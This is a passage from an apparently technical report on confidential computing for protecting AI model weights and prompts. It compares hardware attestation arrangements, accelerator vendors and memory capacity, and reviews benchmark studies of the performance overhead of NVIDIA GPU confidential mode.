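Researchers can examine the software as well as its digests. Apple publishes the software images and some of the source code, and provides a virtual version of a server that researchers can run on a Mac. It offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. Apple discloses more than Google did at the launch of Private AI Compute, when the public could see only digests and the results of an audit.

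Apple also tries to provide evidence about the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of components before the servers leave the factory. Several Apple teams then check each server's keys against independent records before Apple certifies them, while an outside observer monitors the process. The observer makes it harder for Apple to secretly certify an imitation server. Users still have to trust that the observer saw everything relevant and that the chip works as Apple describes.

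In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, on servers with Intel TDX CPUs and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Google runs these servers but doesn't hold Intel's or NVIDIA's signing keys, so Apple can check the servers without relying only on Google.

This arrangement depends on Intel and NVIDIA instead of Apple's own root of trust, and it has the weaknesses of their hardware, including those that the physical attacks of 2025 exposed. Apple would have to rely on Google's physical security to prevent a similar attack, while at its own sites it can control who approaches the servers.

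Apple had a working TEE on its own chips but still went to NVIDIA for additional capacity, which suggests that confidential accelerators for large models were scarce in 2026. Its chips may have been too slow for the larger models, or it may not have been able to make enough servers. Either explanation would mean that a company can design its own confidential accelerator and still depend on NVIDIA's supply.

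Apple used NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, even though Google makes its own TPUs. Google was already running Private AI Compute on TPUs, but it checked those servers against its own internal values. The 8tx was not yet available to customers in November. NVIDIA's attestation may have been the only kind in Google's cloud that Apple could verify at the necessary scale, although price, software or TPU supply could also explain the decision.

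### When the operator vouches for its own chip

Amazon does not have NVIDIA's signing key for the NVIDIA GPUs in its cloud, but it controls the signing system for its own Trainium chips. It could therefore in principle approve a Trainium machine that has no protection, as a thief with a stolen signing key could.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that, for attestation, a service provider has to promise that the root of trust's private key will not leak and that the hardware will measure and sign the software correctly. If the provider also designed the hardware, no other company vouches for these promises. The table shows how the companies divide these roles.

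| System | Designer of the accelerator | Operator | Who vouches for the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI Compute | Google | Google | Google |
| TPU 8tx in Google Cloud | Google | Google | Not published; AMD vouches for the CPU |
| TPU 8tx at another company's site | Google | The other company | Not published; AMD vouches for the CPU |
| Trainium on EC2 | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple chips | Apple | Apple | Apple |
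| Private Cloud Compute in Google Cloud | NVIDIA | Google | NVIDIA |

Trainium offers customers more than the operator's promise as protection against a flaw in NVIDIA's hardware, because it uses a different design and different keys. A model owner could withdraw approval from NVIDIA's GPUs and move to Trainium. Nitro also protects the weights from other customers and from most individual employees. An intruder with one employee's password could not sign a false report, provided Amazon guards its signing keys properly.

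A chip from the operator gives the customer little protection from the operator as a whole. It is not an independent check if a government orders the company to copy a model, or if an attacker takes over both its data centres and its signing system. NCC Group's favourable judgement likewise excluded a decision by Google as a whole.

Using another company's TEE makes a betrayal by the cloud company harder to carry out and hide, but not impossible, because the cloud company still has physical access to the hardware. It could repeat the 2025 attack on Intel's CPU on its own premises, but it would have to send people to a server, attach equipment and keep the work secret. With its own chip, it might need only a few people with access to the signing system.

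The cloud companies answer this objection with audits, published digests and formal proofs. An audit can find mistakes and show that the design matches the company's description. Google's and Amazon's audits are useful for this, but both companies chose and hired the auditor, and an audit describes a system at one point in time. A model owner would learn more from repeated reviews that included the signing system and unannounced checks of servers.

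Published digests provide ongoing protection because they make it harder to change the software in secret. They are most useful when outsiders can also build the software from its source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even audited source code gives no assurance if one party controls the build, because that party could add something before distributing the program. They prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the result matches the published program exactly.

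A company that can sign false attestation reports could defeat even a perfect ledger. It could run an unprotected server and sign a report containing the approved program's digest, which would match the one in the ledger. A formal proof has the same limitation, because it establishes what the verified code does, not which code is running on a distant machine. These measures protect well against mistakes and unauthorised changes, but they protect a customer from the operator only if the attestation reports are true.

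A stronger remedy is to have different companies hold the signing keys and the machines. Apple does this when it uses NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. Google could do something similar with the 8tx. It has begun to let customers install TPUs in their own data centres, and Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told reporters that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx there, according to TechRadar. Oracle also plans to offer TPUs on its cloud.

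If Oracle ran an 8tx, Google would be in NVIDIA's usual position. It could vouch for the chip but would not have routine access to the server. To steal a model, Google would need Oracle's help or a hardware backdoor. This separation would disappear if Google managed the TPUs remotely or if Oracle had to use a verifier that Google controlled. A model owner would need to know who can update the TPU's firmware and who decides whether its attestation passes.

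## How many independent options exist for a large model

As of early December 2026, only NVIDIA's accelerators are available to a model owner who wants to rent protected hardware from one company and have a different company vouch for it. A looser definition of an option raises the count to two designers, and the loosest raises it to four. Each designer counts once, however many products it sells, because a leaked signing key or a flaw in shared firmware could affect several of its products. Apple does not count because its servers run only its own AI service.

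### Fitting a trillion parameters into one protected domain

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has about 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of weights. It also needs memory for the KV cache, which grows with every conversation in progress. If the model does not fit on a group of accelerators that share one security boundary, the owner must protect the traffic between groups another way.

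Eight B200s with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each have 1,464 gigabytes in total, which leaves 464 gigabytes after the weights are loaded. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token (the real figure varies widely between models), a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes. The server then has room for about 46 such conversations at once, or fewer after allowing for working memory. Eight H200s, from the older Hopper generation, have 1,128 gigabytes and room for about 12. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes and cannot hold the weights.

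A full rack has enough memory to remove the problem. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so the 72 in an NVL72 rack have 20.7 terabytes. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives 31 terabytes for the 72 MI455X GPUs in AMD's rack. AMD has since added the MI450X, which has less memory and is cheaper to equip. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) describes it as keeping the rack's throughput. Even if each GPU had half the MI455X's memory, a rack would have about 15.6 terabytes.

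The cloud companies' chips also have enough memory, but there is doubt about their protection. Google can join up to 9,216 of its seventh-generation TPUs, called Ironwood, into a pod with 1.77 petabytes of memory (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025, *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*). Each chip has 192 gigabytes, so six could hold the weights. NAND Research's *AWS Releases Trainium3, Teases Trainium4* describes a system of 144 Trainium3 chips with 144 gigabytes each, or 20.7 terabytes in total, the same as a Rubin rack.

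| Accelerator family | Own TEE | Encrypted links between chips | Attestation an outsider can check | CPU TEE required | Who can rent it | Can one protected domain hold the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Any customer | H100: no; H200: barely (1.13 TB) |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on bare metal | Any customer | Yes (1.46 TB on eight B200s) |
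| NVIDIA Rubin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on bare metal | Google has announced instances | Yes (20.7 TB per rack) |
| AMD Instinct up to MI355X | No | None documented | No | Yes, for bridging | Any customer, without a GPU TEE | No |
| AMD MI400 | Yes | Optional | Not published | Yes | No confirmed confidential service | On paper (31 TB per rack) |
| Google TPU up to Ironwood | No | Not published | No | Google does not allow the combination | Google's customers, without a TEE | No |
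| Google TPU 8tx | Reported | Not published | Not published | Yes | Nobody yet | Size not published |
| Amazon Trainium | No | None documented | Of the host's software only | No, it relies on Nitro | Amazon's customers | Only if the owner trusts Nitro (20.7 TB) |
| Microsoft Maia | None documented | Yes | No | Not documented | No confidential service | No |
| Intel Gaudi, Huawei Ascend | None documented | None documented | No | Yes, for bridging | No confidential service | No |

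### Four designers on paper, one in practice

NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon all document some protection for another company's model while an accelerator is processing it. Four is a generous count because it includes Amazon's Trainium, whose protection comes from the host, and Google's TPU 8tx, which is not yet on sale. It excludes Maia because Microsoft documents only link encryption for it.

If the customer must also be able to verify the attestation, only two options remain, NVIDIA and Amazon. AMD and Google have not published the certificates and reference values that a key service would need for the MI455X or the 8tx. Amazon qualifies because customers can check its instance attestation, which AWS (2025) extended to machines with AI chips and GPUs. However, that report comes from Nitro and covers only the machine's software. If the owner requires a report signed by the accelerator itself,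 only NVIDIA qualifies.

NVIDIA is also the only option left if the hardware must be available now from a company other than its designer. Only Amazon rents out Trainium. Oracle will be the first large cloud company to offer TPUs outside Google Cloud, but *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* (Barrett and Bartoletti, 2026) gives the date as 2027 and does not say that the offer includes the 8tx.

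AMD looks closest to becoming the second independent option. It does not run a large public cloud, so customers will normally rent its Helios racks from another company. *AMD launches full-stack compute for agentic AI* (Davison, 2026) reported in July that the racks were in production, and Microsoft plans to offer them on Azure. *Microsoft will deploy AMD's Helios rack-scale AI accelerator 'at scale' on Azure* (Kampman, 2026) noted that the size of Microsoft's purchase was unclear. To count as an option, AMD would have to publish what a verifier needs, and at least one cloud company would have to rent out the racks with their protections switched on. Both could happen in 2027 without new hardware.

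### What the main clouds rent out

The confidential GPU machines listed by the main clouds are far too small for a trillion-parameter model. Google sells two types, each with one GPU. According to Google Cloud's *Release notes*, a machine with an H100 and an Intel CPU running TDX became generally available in July 2025. A machine with an RTX PRO 6000 and an AMD CPU followed in August 2026. The AMD machine uses SEV, which lacks the protection against memory tampering in the newer SEV-SNP.

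The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the RTX PRO 6000 has 96, so the weights alone would need 13 H100 machines or 11 RTX PRO 6000 machines. According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, neither type supports clusters that spread one job over several machines. At 8 bits per parameter, the largest model a customer could run on either type therefore has somewhat fewer than 100 billion parameters.

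Microsoft's *GPU options* similarly lists one family of confidential GPU machines, which combines the H100 with AMD CPUs and SEV-SNP. Amazon's offering is less clear. elsiejang1 writes that customers can use NVIDIA's confidential mode with Nitro on Amazon's GPU machines, but the instance attestation Amazon announced relies on Nitro's measurements. An owner would need to confirm that a particular machine also supplies the GPU's report.

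Smaller cloud companies have moved faster. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* reports that Corvex put such a system into production in March 2026, with Intel TDX on the CPU and encryption between the GPUs. An HGX B200 has eight GPUs, enough for the trillion-parameter model.

NVIDIA launched its bare-metal option in October. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also extended support to racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs with Grace CPUs, and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with Intel or AMD hosts. Since Grace has no TEE, protection on the Grace racks presumably depends on the tenant's exclusive control of the host. Google is adding support to its A4X Max machines, which use these Grace racks. CoreWeave, Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing.

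Large customers can evidently get configurations that the catalogues don't list. Apple's service in Google Cloud combines Intel TDX with Blackwell GPUs, which neither of Google's listed machine types does. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) adds that the service also includes Google's Titan chip and open-source host software that the companies engineered together. A model owner with less bargaining power than Apple may find that nobody will configure the hardware for them, even though it exists.

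### What the AI labs use

NVIDIA's share of all AI computing is smaller than its share of confidential AI computing. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, attributes more than 60 per cent of total AI chip capacity to NVIDIA and most of the rest to Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. This estimate is based on company disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage, so the shares are approximate.

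Google is the main exception to NVIDIA's dominance. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of all AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and TPUs supply about three quarters of that. Google's TPUs would therefore make up about 19 per cent of the world total. The other very large cloud companies rely mainly on NVIDIA.

The leading labs differ in much the same way. OpenAI uses mostly NVIDIA chips and rents most of its computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but it also has agreements for AMD and Broadcom hardware. Google trains and serves Gemini on TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs for Claude, and Vahdat and Lohmeyer reported in late 2025 that it planned to use up to one million TPUs.

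Anthropic co-wrote the analysis that recommends a TEE inside the accelerator, but it serves Claude partly on chips without one. This is not necessarily careless, since a lab can instead bridge an accelerator to a protected host or rely on strict control of the data centre. A lab that uses NVIDIA GPUs may also not have turned on confidential mode. elsiejang1 notes that a lab could keep its most sensitive weights on hardware with confidential computing, but that this becomes harder as its hardware becomes more varied.

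The clearest commercial uses are in buildings the model owner has little control over. NVIDIA lists a project in which Dell and the AI company SpaceXAI protect model weights on Blackwell GPUs at customers' sites. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, plans to add NVIDIA's bare-metal option to its Model Vault service.

### What separate designs still share

TSMC manufactures accelerators for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, so for planning purposes it is a shared supply risk. A long stoppage at its factories would cut off new hardware from all four, but the accelerators already in data centres would be as secure as before. A dishonest foundry could in principle add a backdoor, but it would have to alter each company's design separately and get every change past that company's tests.

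The same is mostly true of high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A shortage would delay every vendor. If someone found a practical way to tap the memory wiring inside the package, the same method might also work on any accelerator that leaves its memory unencrypted, as the H100 does and the MI455X, Rubin and 8tx may.

SPDM and TDISP pose a security risk but not a supply risk. A flaw in their rules could affect both AMD's and NVIDIA's newest systems, as well as Google's 8tx if it uses AMD's standard method of admitting devices.

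CPUs may be the most serious overlap at present. AMD's EPYC CPUs host Azure's confidential H100s, Google's confidential RTX PRO 6000s, the TPU 8tx and Helios. These systems contain accelerators from three designers, and one serious break in AMD's TEE could expose data on all of them. It could also leave an owner with few alternatives, mainly NVIDIA GPUs with Intel or Vera CPUs, and Trainium.

Intel is a useful alternative to AMD, but it has had security flaws too. Google Cloud announced vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware in February and August 2026, and one affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in April. The announcements came months apart, which slightly supports the assumption that the two designs fail separately. They also show that researchers are still finding flaws in the most thoroughly studied TEEs on the market.

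Amazon will rely more on NVIDIA for its next chip, Trainium4, which it plans to build using NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion technology and rack design. NVIDIA's *Accelerate Innovation in the Cloud* confirms that Amazon will support NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their chips through NVIDIA's links. According to NAND Research, a designer can build a small NVIDIA component into its own accelerator and attach it to NVIDIA's switches, with up to 72 accelerators in one group. NVIDIA could then delay deliveries of Trainium4, which competes with its own chips.

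A flaw in NVLink could compromise the security of both Trainium4 and NVIDIA's own GPUs, depending on where Trainium4 encrypts its data. If Amazon's part of the chip encrypts everything before it reaches NVIDIA's component, the flaw could interrupt the model but not reveal the encrypted data. However, NVLink switches can also speed up tensor parallelism by adding up results from several accelerators as the data pass through, which they cannot do with ordinary encrypted numbers. Amazon would have to give up this feature or let NVIDIA's switches read intermediate results. If it let them, one flaw in the switches could expose data on both kinds of chip.

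### Moving the model and finding capacity

Moving a model to a second vendor's hardware used to require rewriting much of the software, but it has become easier. Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that developers can switch between GPUs and TPUs in vLLM with a few small configuration changes. In October 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which runs programs written for the popular PyTorch framework directly on TPUs. Barrett and Bartoletti describe llm-d 1.0, open-source software that sends requests to a mixed pool of TPUs and GPUs.

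These tools help with ordinary deployment more than with confidential deployment. Each port puts different drivers and compiled code inside the security boundary, and someone has to audit that code and approve its measurements. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the owner has to check that the model still gives acceptable answers.

Capacity may be harder to get than software. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists the confidential H100 machine only as a Spot instance, a cheaper type that Google can take back at any time. Customers cannot reserve one, and Google offers it in three zones. The RTX PRO 6000 machine is available on demand in 36 zones, but its GPU is less suitable for large models.

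The shortage would get worse if a flaw made NVIDIA's GPUs unsafe, because all of its confidential customers would look for other hardware in the same week. If NVIDIA supplied 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the other 40 per cent were idle, that 40 per cent could take on only two thirds of NVIDIA's load. In reality, most of the other capacity is busy and lacks a TEE that customers can check. An owner who needs a dependable fallback therefore has to pay for it in advance. Mujtaba puts the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million.

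### One well-tested design or several new ones

Some security engineers would question whether an owner should want a second vendor yet. NVIDIA's confidential computing is in its third generation. Researchers have published leaks they found in the H100 and have attacked the CPUs beside it for years. AMD's MI455X and Google's 8tx have no comparable public record. Public research matters because vendors and owners can't fix or avoid a flaw that only an attacker knows about.

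Suppose the tested design has a 5 per cent chance of a serious break in a given year and the new one has a 15 per cent chance, independently of each other. An owner who keeps the weights only on the tested design has a 5 per cent chance of exposure. Putting live copies on both nearly quadruples that chance, to about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.85), which matters most to an owner whose main fear is theft of the weights.

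This argument has two weaknesses. First, NVIDIA's GPUs are well tested only compared with their rivals. Gu and colleagues could not fully examine the software that carries the weights, and they tested nothing newer than the H100. Second, a design that runs most of the world's protected models is the most rewarding to attack, so a larger share of attackers will work on it.

A second vendor is also more useful for protecting prompts than for protecting weights. If attackers break the security of the first vendor's hardware, moving the model to unbroken hardware cannot recover stolen weights, but it can protect all the prompts users send afterward.

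An owner can get much of that benefit without the extra exposure by preparing the second platform but keeping the weights off it. The owner would port the software, test it with a model of no value, reserve some capacity and set up the key service to recognise the new hardware, but withhold approval until it is needed. On the same figures, the chance of exposure stays at 5 per cent until the owner switches, and the chance that both designs break in the same year is 0.75 per cent. The owner would have to pay for expensive accelerators that cannot serve the real model while in reserve, although they could run less sensitive work.

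## What confidential mode costs on one vendor's hardware

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic inside an NVIDIA GPU. It mainly slows communication, so the loss of throughput depends on how often the CPU sends the GPU commands and how much data the GPUs exchange. A well-configured server loses about 1 to 3 per cent, while one running standard software can lose more than a third. Any plan to divide a model between vendors has to be judged against the well-configured server.

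### Two costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with Intel CPUs and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same hardware, once with the GPUs' confidential mode on and the virtual machine inside TDX, and once with neither. The difference in performance between the runs therefore includes the overhead of protecting the CPU as well as the GPU.

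The CPU runs a model by sending the GPU a stream of commands, each of which starts a small GPU program such as a matrix multiplication. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command has to pass through an encrypted channel. The added delay of about 12 microseconds doesn't depend on how much work the command starts. Asad and Grunseid treat this delay as a minimum, since they measured about 31 microseconds per command when one confidential virtual machine held all eight GPUs.

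Confidential mode also slows all data that crosses encrypted NVLink. Between four B200s, bandwidth fell by 11 to 12 per cent when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data, and by 18 per cent when their arithmetic units did. In an all-reduce, an exchange in which the GPUs add up their partial results, bandwidth fell by 16 per cent, from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, although the paper's table gives the loss as 10 per cent. Small messages slowed more, with a short write to another GPU taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

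Confidential mode also reserves about 700 megabytes of each B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory. It does not increase power use.

### How 185 commands cost a third of the throughput

Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 using vLLM. The server handled eight requests at once, so each decode step produced eight tokens. In normal mode it generated 1,772 tokens per second, or one step every 4.51 milliseconds (8 ÷ 1,772). In confidential mode it generated 1,179 tokens per second, or one step every 6.79 milliseconds. Confidential mode therefore added about 2.3 milliseconds to each step and reduced throughput by a third.

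At roughly 12 microseconds each, about 185 commands would account for the delay. vLLM does send many commands per step, because it divides the model's work at every attention layer. But Asad and Grunseid got the figure of 185 by dividing the measured delay by the time per command, so it is not independent evidence for their explanation.

Better evidence comes from a test program that imitates decode without any serving software. It sent about 181 commands per step, and confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. This supports the idea that the commands cause the slowdown, but the increase is about 21 microseconds per command. The 12-microsecond figure is therefore useful for rough estimates but may be too low for a particular program.

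A fixed delay matters less when each step takes longer. If the server handled enough requests for a normal step to take 20 milliseconds, an extra 2.3 milliseconds would reduce throughput by only about 10 per cent. Asad and Grunseid expect this software to lose around 15 per cent of its throughput at common production batch sizes.

### How software removes most of the loss

A CUDA graph records a series of commands so that the CPU can start them all with a single command. When Asad and Grunseid captured the whole step of their test program in a graph, the step took 2.59 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.50 in normal mode. The graph removed almost all of the loss without changing the GPU's arithmetic. Serving software rarely captures an entire step, but capturing more of it reduces the number of commands the CPU has to send.

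A second problem, which graphs do not solve, arises when the CPU reads new tokens back from the GPU. SGLang normally copies them while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode the copy passes through the encrypted bounce buffers and the program must wait for it to finish, so the GPU sits idle. On one B200 with unpatched SGLang, Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput. With 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 per cent and power use from 687 to 543 watts.

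The fix is to give the copy to a separate worker thread, which waits for it while the main program prepares more work. With this patch and several others, Qwen2.5-72B on one B200 lost less than 1 per cent at up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 per cent and the worst was 6.5 per cent.

Model size confounds this before-and-after comparison, because the patched model was nine times as large and its longer steps would have hidden more of the delay anyway. However, Asad and Grunseid report that the worker cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched normal mode.

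Another patch fixes how the software chooses GPU programs. Serving software often measures the speed of several versions of a program and keeps the fastest. Confidential mode restricts the usual timers because precise timing could leak information, so the software may choose a slow version. The patch makes the software read a different clock on the GPU.

Some models lose little throughput even without the worker. Nemotron-3-Super's design forces SGLang to finish one step before preparing the next, so there is no overlap to lose. Its throughput fell by only 1.7 to 2.8 per cent.

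### Why tensor parallelism costs more

Tensor parallelism requires all-reduces in every layer, and the measured fall in all-reduce bandwidth makes them take about 19 per cent longer. If they take 20 per cent of a normal step and do not overlap with other work, the whole step takes 3.7 per cent longer. Handling more requests at once does not reduce this overhead per request, as it does the overhead of commands, because each extra request adds data to the all-reduces.

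Expert parallelism places different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs and sends each token only to the experts selected for it. Data parallelism gives each GPU separate requests and a full copy of the layers that process them. When a server uses data parallelism for the attention layers and expert parallelism for the rest, attention requires no all-reduce.

Asad and Grunseid compared the two approaches by lengthening prompts from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. MiniMax-M2.7, which used tensor parallelism in its attention layers, lost 9.0 per cent at the shortest length and 14.5 per cent at the longest. The loss for Qwen3.5-397B, which used data and expert parallelism, fell from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent. The models and numbers of GPUs also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parallelism, but the opposite trends are what the explanation predicts.

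The loss is also smaller when answers are longer. Prefill exchanges data for the whole prompt at once, while each decode step exchanges data for only one token per request. Some of the encryption also happens while decode is waiting for memory, so it adds less delay. With 1,024-token prompts and patched software, MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14.4 per cent with 256-token answers and 7.0 per cent with 1,024-token answers.

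Asad and Grunseid repeated the test with 2,048-token answers five times in each of two sessions and found losses of 2.8 and 3.6 per cent. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss to 1.5 per cent and kept 94 per cent of the throughput. The headline range of 1 to 3 per cent therefore applies to patched servers generating fairly long answers. Most of their other multi-GPU figures come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points.

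Training exchanges more data than inference and has no long decode phase to hide the overhead. On eight B200s, confidential mode lengthened each training step by 13 per cent for a 41-billion-parameter dense model and by 11 per cent for a mixture-of-experts model. The increase was 24 per cent when the dense model used 8-bit arithmetic.

An earlier estimate for training was far worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that encrypting traffic among four GPUs made training 8.68 times slower on average. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this use, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. Blackwell's dedicated encryption hardware probably explains most of the difference. In the same study, sending fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown for the largest model from 41.6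 times to about 3.

### The encrypted path between CPU and GPU

Large transfers between the CPU and a confidential GPU run at roughly 10 gigabytes per second. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports measured speeds of 11.3 gigabytes per second to a B300, compared with 55.5 in normal mode, and 10.0 to an H200. The limit has therefore hardly changed between GPU generations.

Asad and Grunseid found that extra CPU threads did not help, and that 16 threads cut the speed of transfers to the GPU to 5.4 gigabytes per second. They concluded that only using more GPUs would increase the total speed. But Yin and Wang raised the speed on one B300 to 34 gigabytes per second by running several processes, each with its own CUDA context, the session through which a program uses a GPU.

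The slow path matters little once the weights and KV cache are in GPU memory, but it slows loading. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would take 100 seconds to load over a single path at 10 gigabytes per second. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of the model at that speed in parallel, it would take about 12.5 seconds.

In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, which occupies 59 gibibytes. A loader that prepared eight CUDA contexts in advance took 8.4 seconds. Both tests used confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference reflects the choice of loader rather than the slowdown from confidential mode.

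Frequent model loading can be the largest source of slowdown in confidential mode. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that switched between three models as requests arrived. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher in normal mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41 per cent. Inference speed between switches was the same in both modes.

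Confidential mode can also delay responses when a server moves the KV cache. Some servers store the caches of inactive conversations in CPU memory and copy them back to the GPU when the user returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests on a B300, confidential mode increased the wait for the first token after such a copy from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Changing how vLLM scheduled its work reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds.

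### Why the published figures disagree

Tests of the older Hopper GPUs gave very different results. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported small losses on the H100 and H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. The table compares these results with other tests in which the model stayed loaded, and gives each loss as a share of normal throughput.

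| Study | Hardware | Serving software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | vLLM | About 0 to 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H200 | vLLM | 2 to 9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD host | vLLM | 4.4 to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel host | Not named | 15.0 and 17.5% |
| *EnclaveX* | One H200, Intel host | TensorRT-LLM | About 26 to 39% |
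| Yin and Wang | One B300, Intel host | vLLM, default settings | 13 to 28% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Intel host | Patched SGLang | 1.0 to 7.5% |

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from calculating percentages on different bases. Wang and colleagues reported gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, dividing by the confidential speed instead of the normal one. *EnclaveX* reported overheads of 35 to 63 per cent. The delays between tokens in the same tests suggest that these figures also use the confidential speed as the base, and the table converts them on that assumption.

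Slow tests can make confidential mode seem to add almost no delay. Zhu and colleagues found no measurable loss for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, but the model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. At 4 bits per parameter, the GPU could have read the weights from memory in about 9 milliseconds. Their software was so slow that an added delay of 2 or 3 milliseconds would have been too small to notice.

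Faster hardware increases the percentage lost, because a fixed delay takes up more of a shorter step. Yin and Wang report that the same workload lost about 10 per cent on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26 per cent on a B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. Smaller batches increase the loss for the same reason. In the *EnclaveX* tests, it was greatest with one request at a time and smallest with 64.

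Confidential mode can slow a server near its limit by more than the average loss suggests. In the Google Cloud tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in normal mode. At 32 requests, users typically waited 20.8 seconds for the first token in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity for similar servers.

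NVIDIA claims that confidential mode runs at up to 98 per cent of normal speed, but only two of its 14 tests of Qwen3.5-397B reached that figure. The tests used different combinations of prompt length and number of requests. The average loss was about 3.9 per cent, and the loss was generally smaller for longer prompts. NVIDIA lists time to first token among the metrics it collected but omits it from its table of results. The losses it does report are close to those Asad and Grunseid report for patched software on several GPUs.

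The two Blackwell studies disagree about the cause of the losses on unpatched servers. Asad and Grunseid blame the number of commands for vLLM's loss. Yin and Wang blame small copies from the CPU to the GPU, which took 44 times as long in confidential mode and accounted for nearly all the lost time in their profile of vLLM. They also found that running without CUDA graphs slowed both modes equally, which contradicts the results of Asad and Grunseid's test program.

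The two teams' direct measurements of small copies differ less than their explanations do. Yin and Wang timed a 32-byte copy at about 40 microseconds, and Asad and Grunseid's figures imply about 31 microseconds for 4 kilobytes. The copies inside vLLM averaged 1,389 microseconds, so they may have spent most of that time waiting for something else. This is hard to check because confidential mode disables the GPU's profiling tools.

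Both pairs of researchers recommend keeping the CPU's copies from delaying the GPU, so the dispute matters less to a model owner. Yin and Wang first did this by turning off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which tries to overlap copies with other work. This reduced the loss for a 27-billion-parameter model from 21 to 9 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining loss came from giving up the overlap, since normal mode with the same setting was only 1 per cent faster than confidential mode.

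They also tried a worker thread like the one in SGLang's patches. With 512 simultaneous requests, it reached 92 per cent of normal throughput. They write in their abstract that the patch recovers up to 92 per cent of the gap, but by their figures it closed only about half.

Many of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Yin, Wang, Zhu and another of Zhu's co-authors work for Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services. Some of the *EnclaveX* team work for Scontain, whose confidential computing software they tested. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a similar interest. Intel supported Chrapek and colleagues. But not all of the sellers' figures are flattering, and Phala's staff published some of the largest losses.

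### What the measurements leave out

Traffic between servers is the most important gap for anyone who wants to split a model across them. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. The data must instead go through the CPU at each end, crossing the slow encrypted path twice. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this limited traffic to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 in normal mode. Neither Blackwell study measured traffic between servers.

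Asad and Grunseid also left out attestation and the time to start a confidential virtual machine. *EnclaveX* measured attestation of an Intel CPU and an H200 at 1.16 seconds on average. Conditions were favourable, because the verifier ran on the same machine, Intel's certificates were already stored there, and the test skipped some checks that the pre-production hardware could not pass. Yin and Wang report that assigning a group of B300s to a tenant takes 10 to 20 seconds. No published test covers the whole process from resetting the GPUs to answering the first prompt.

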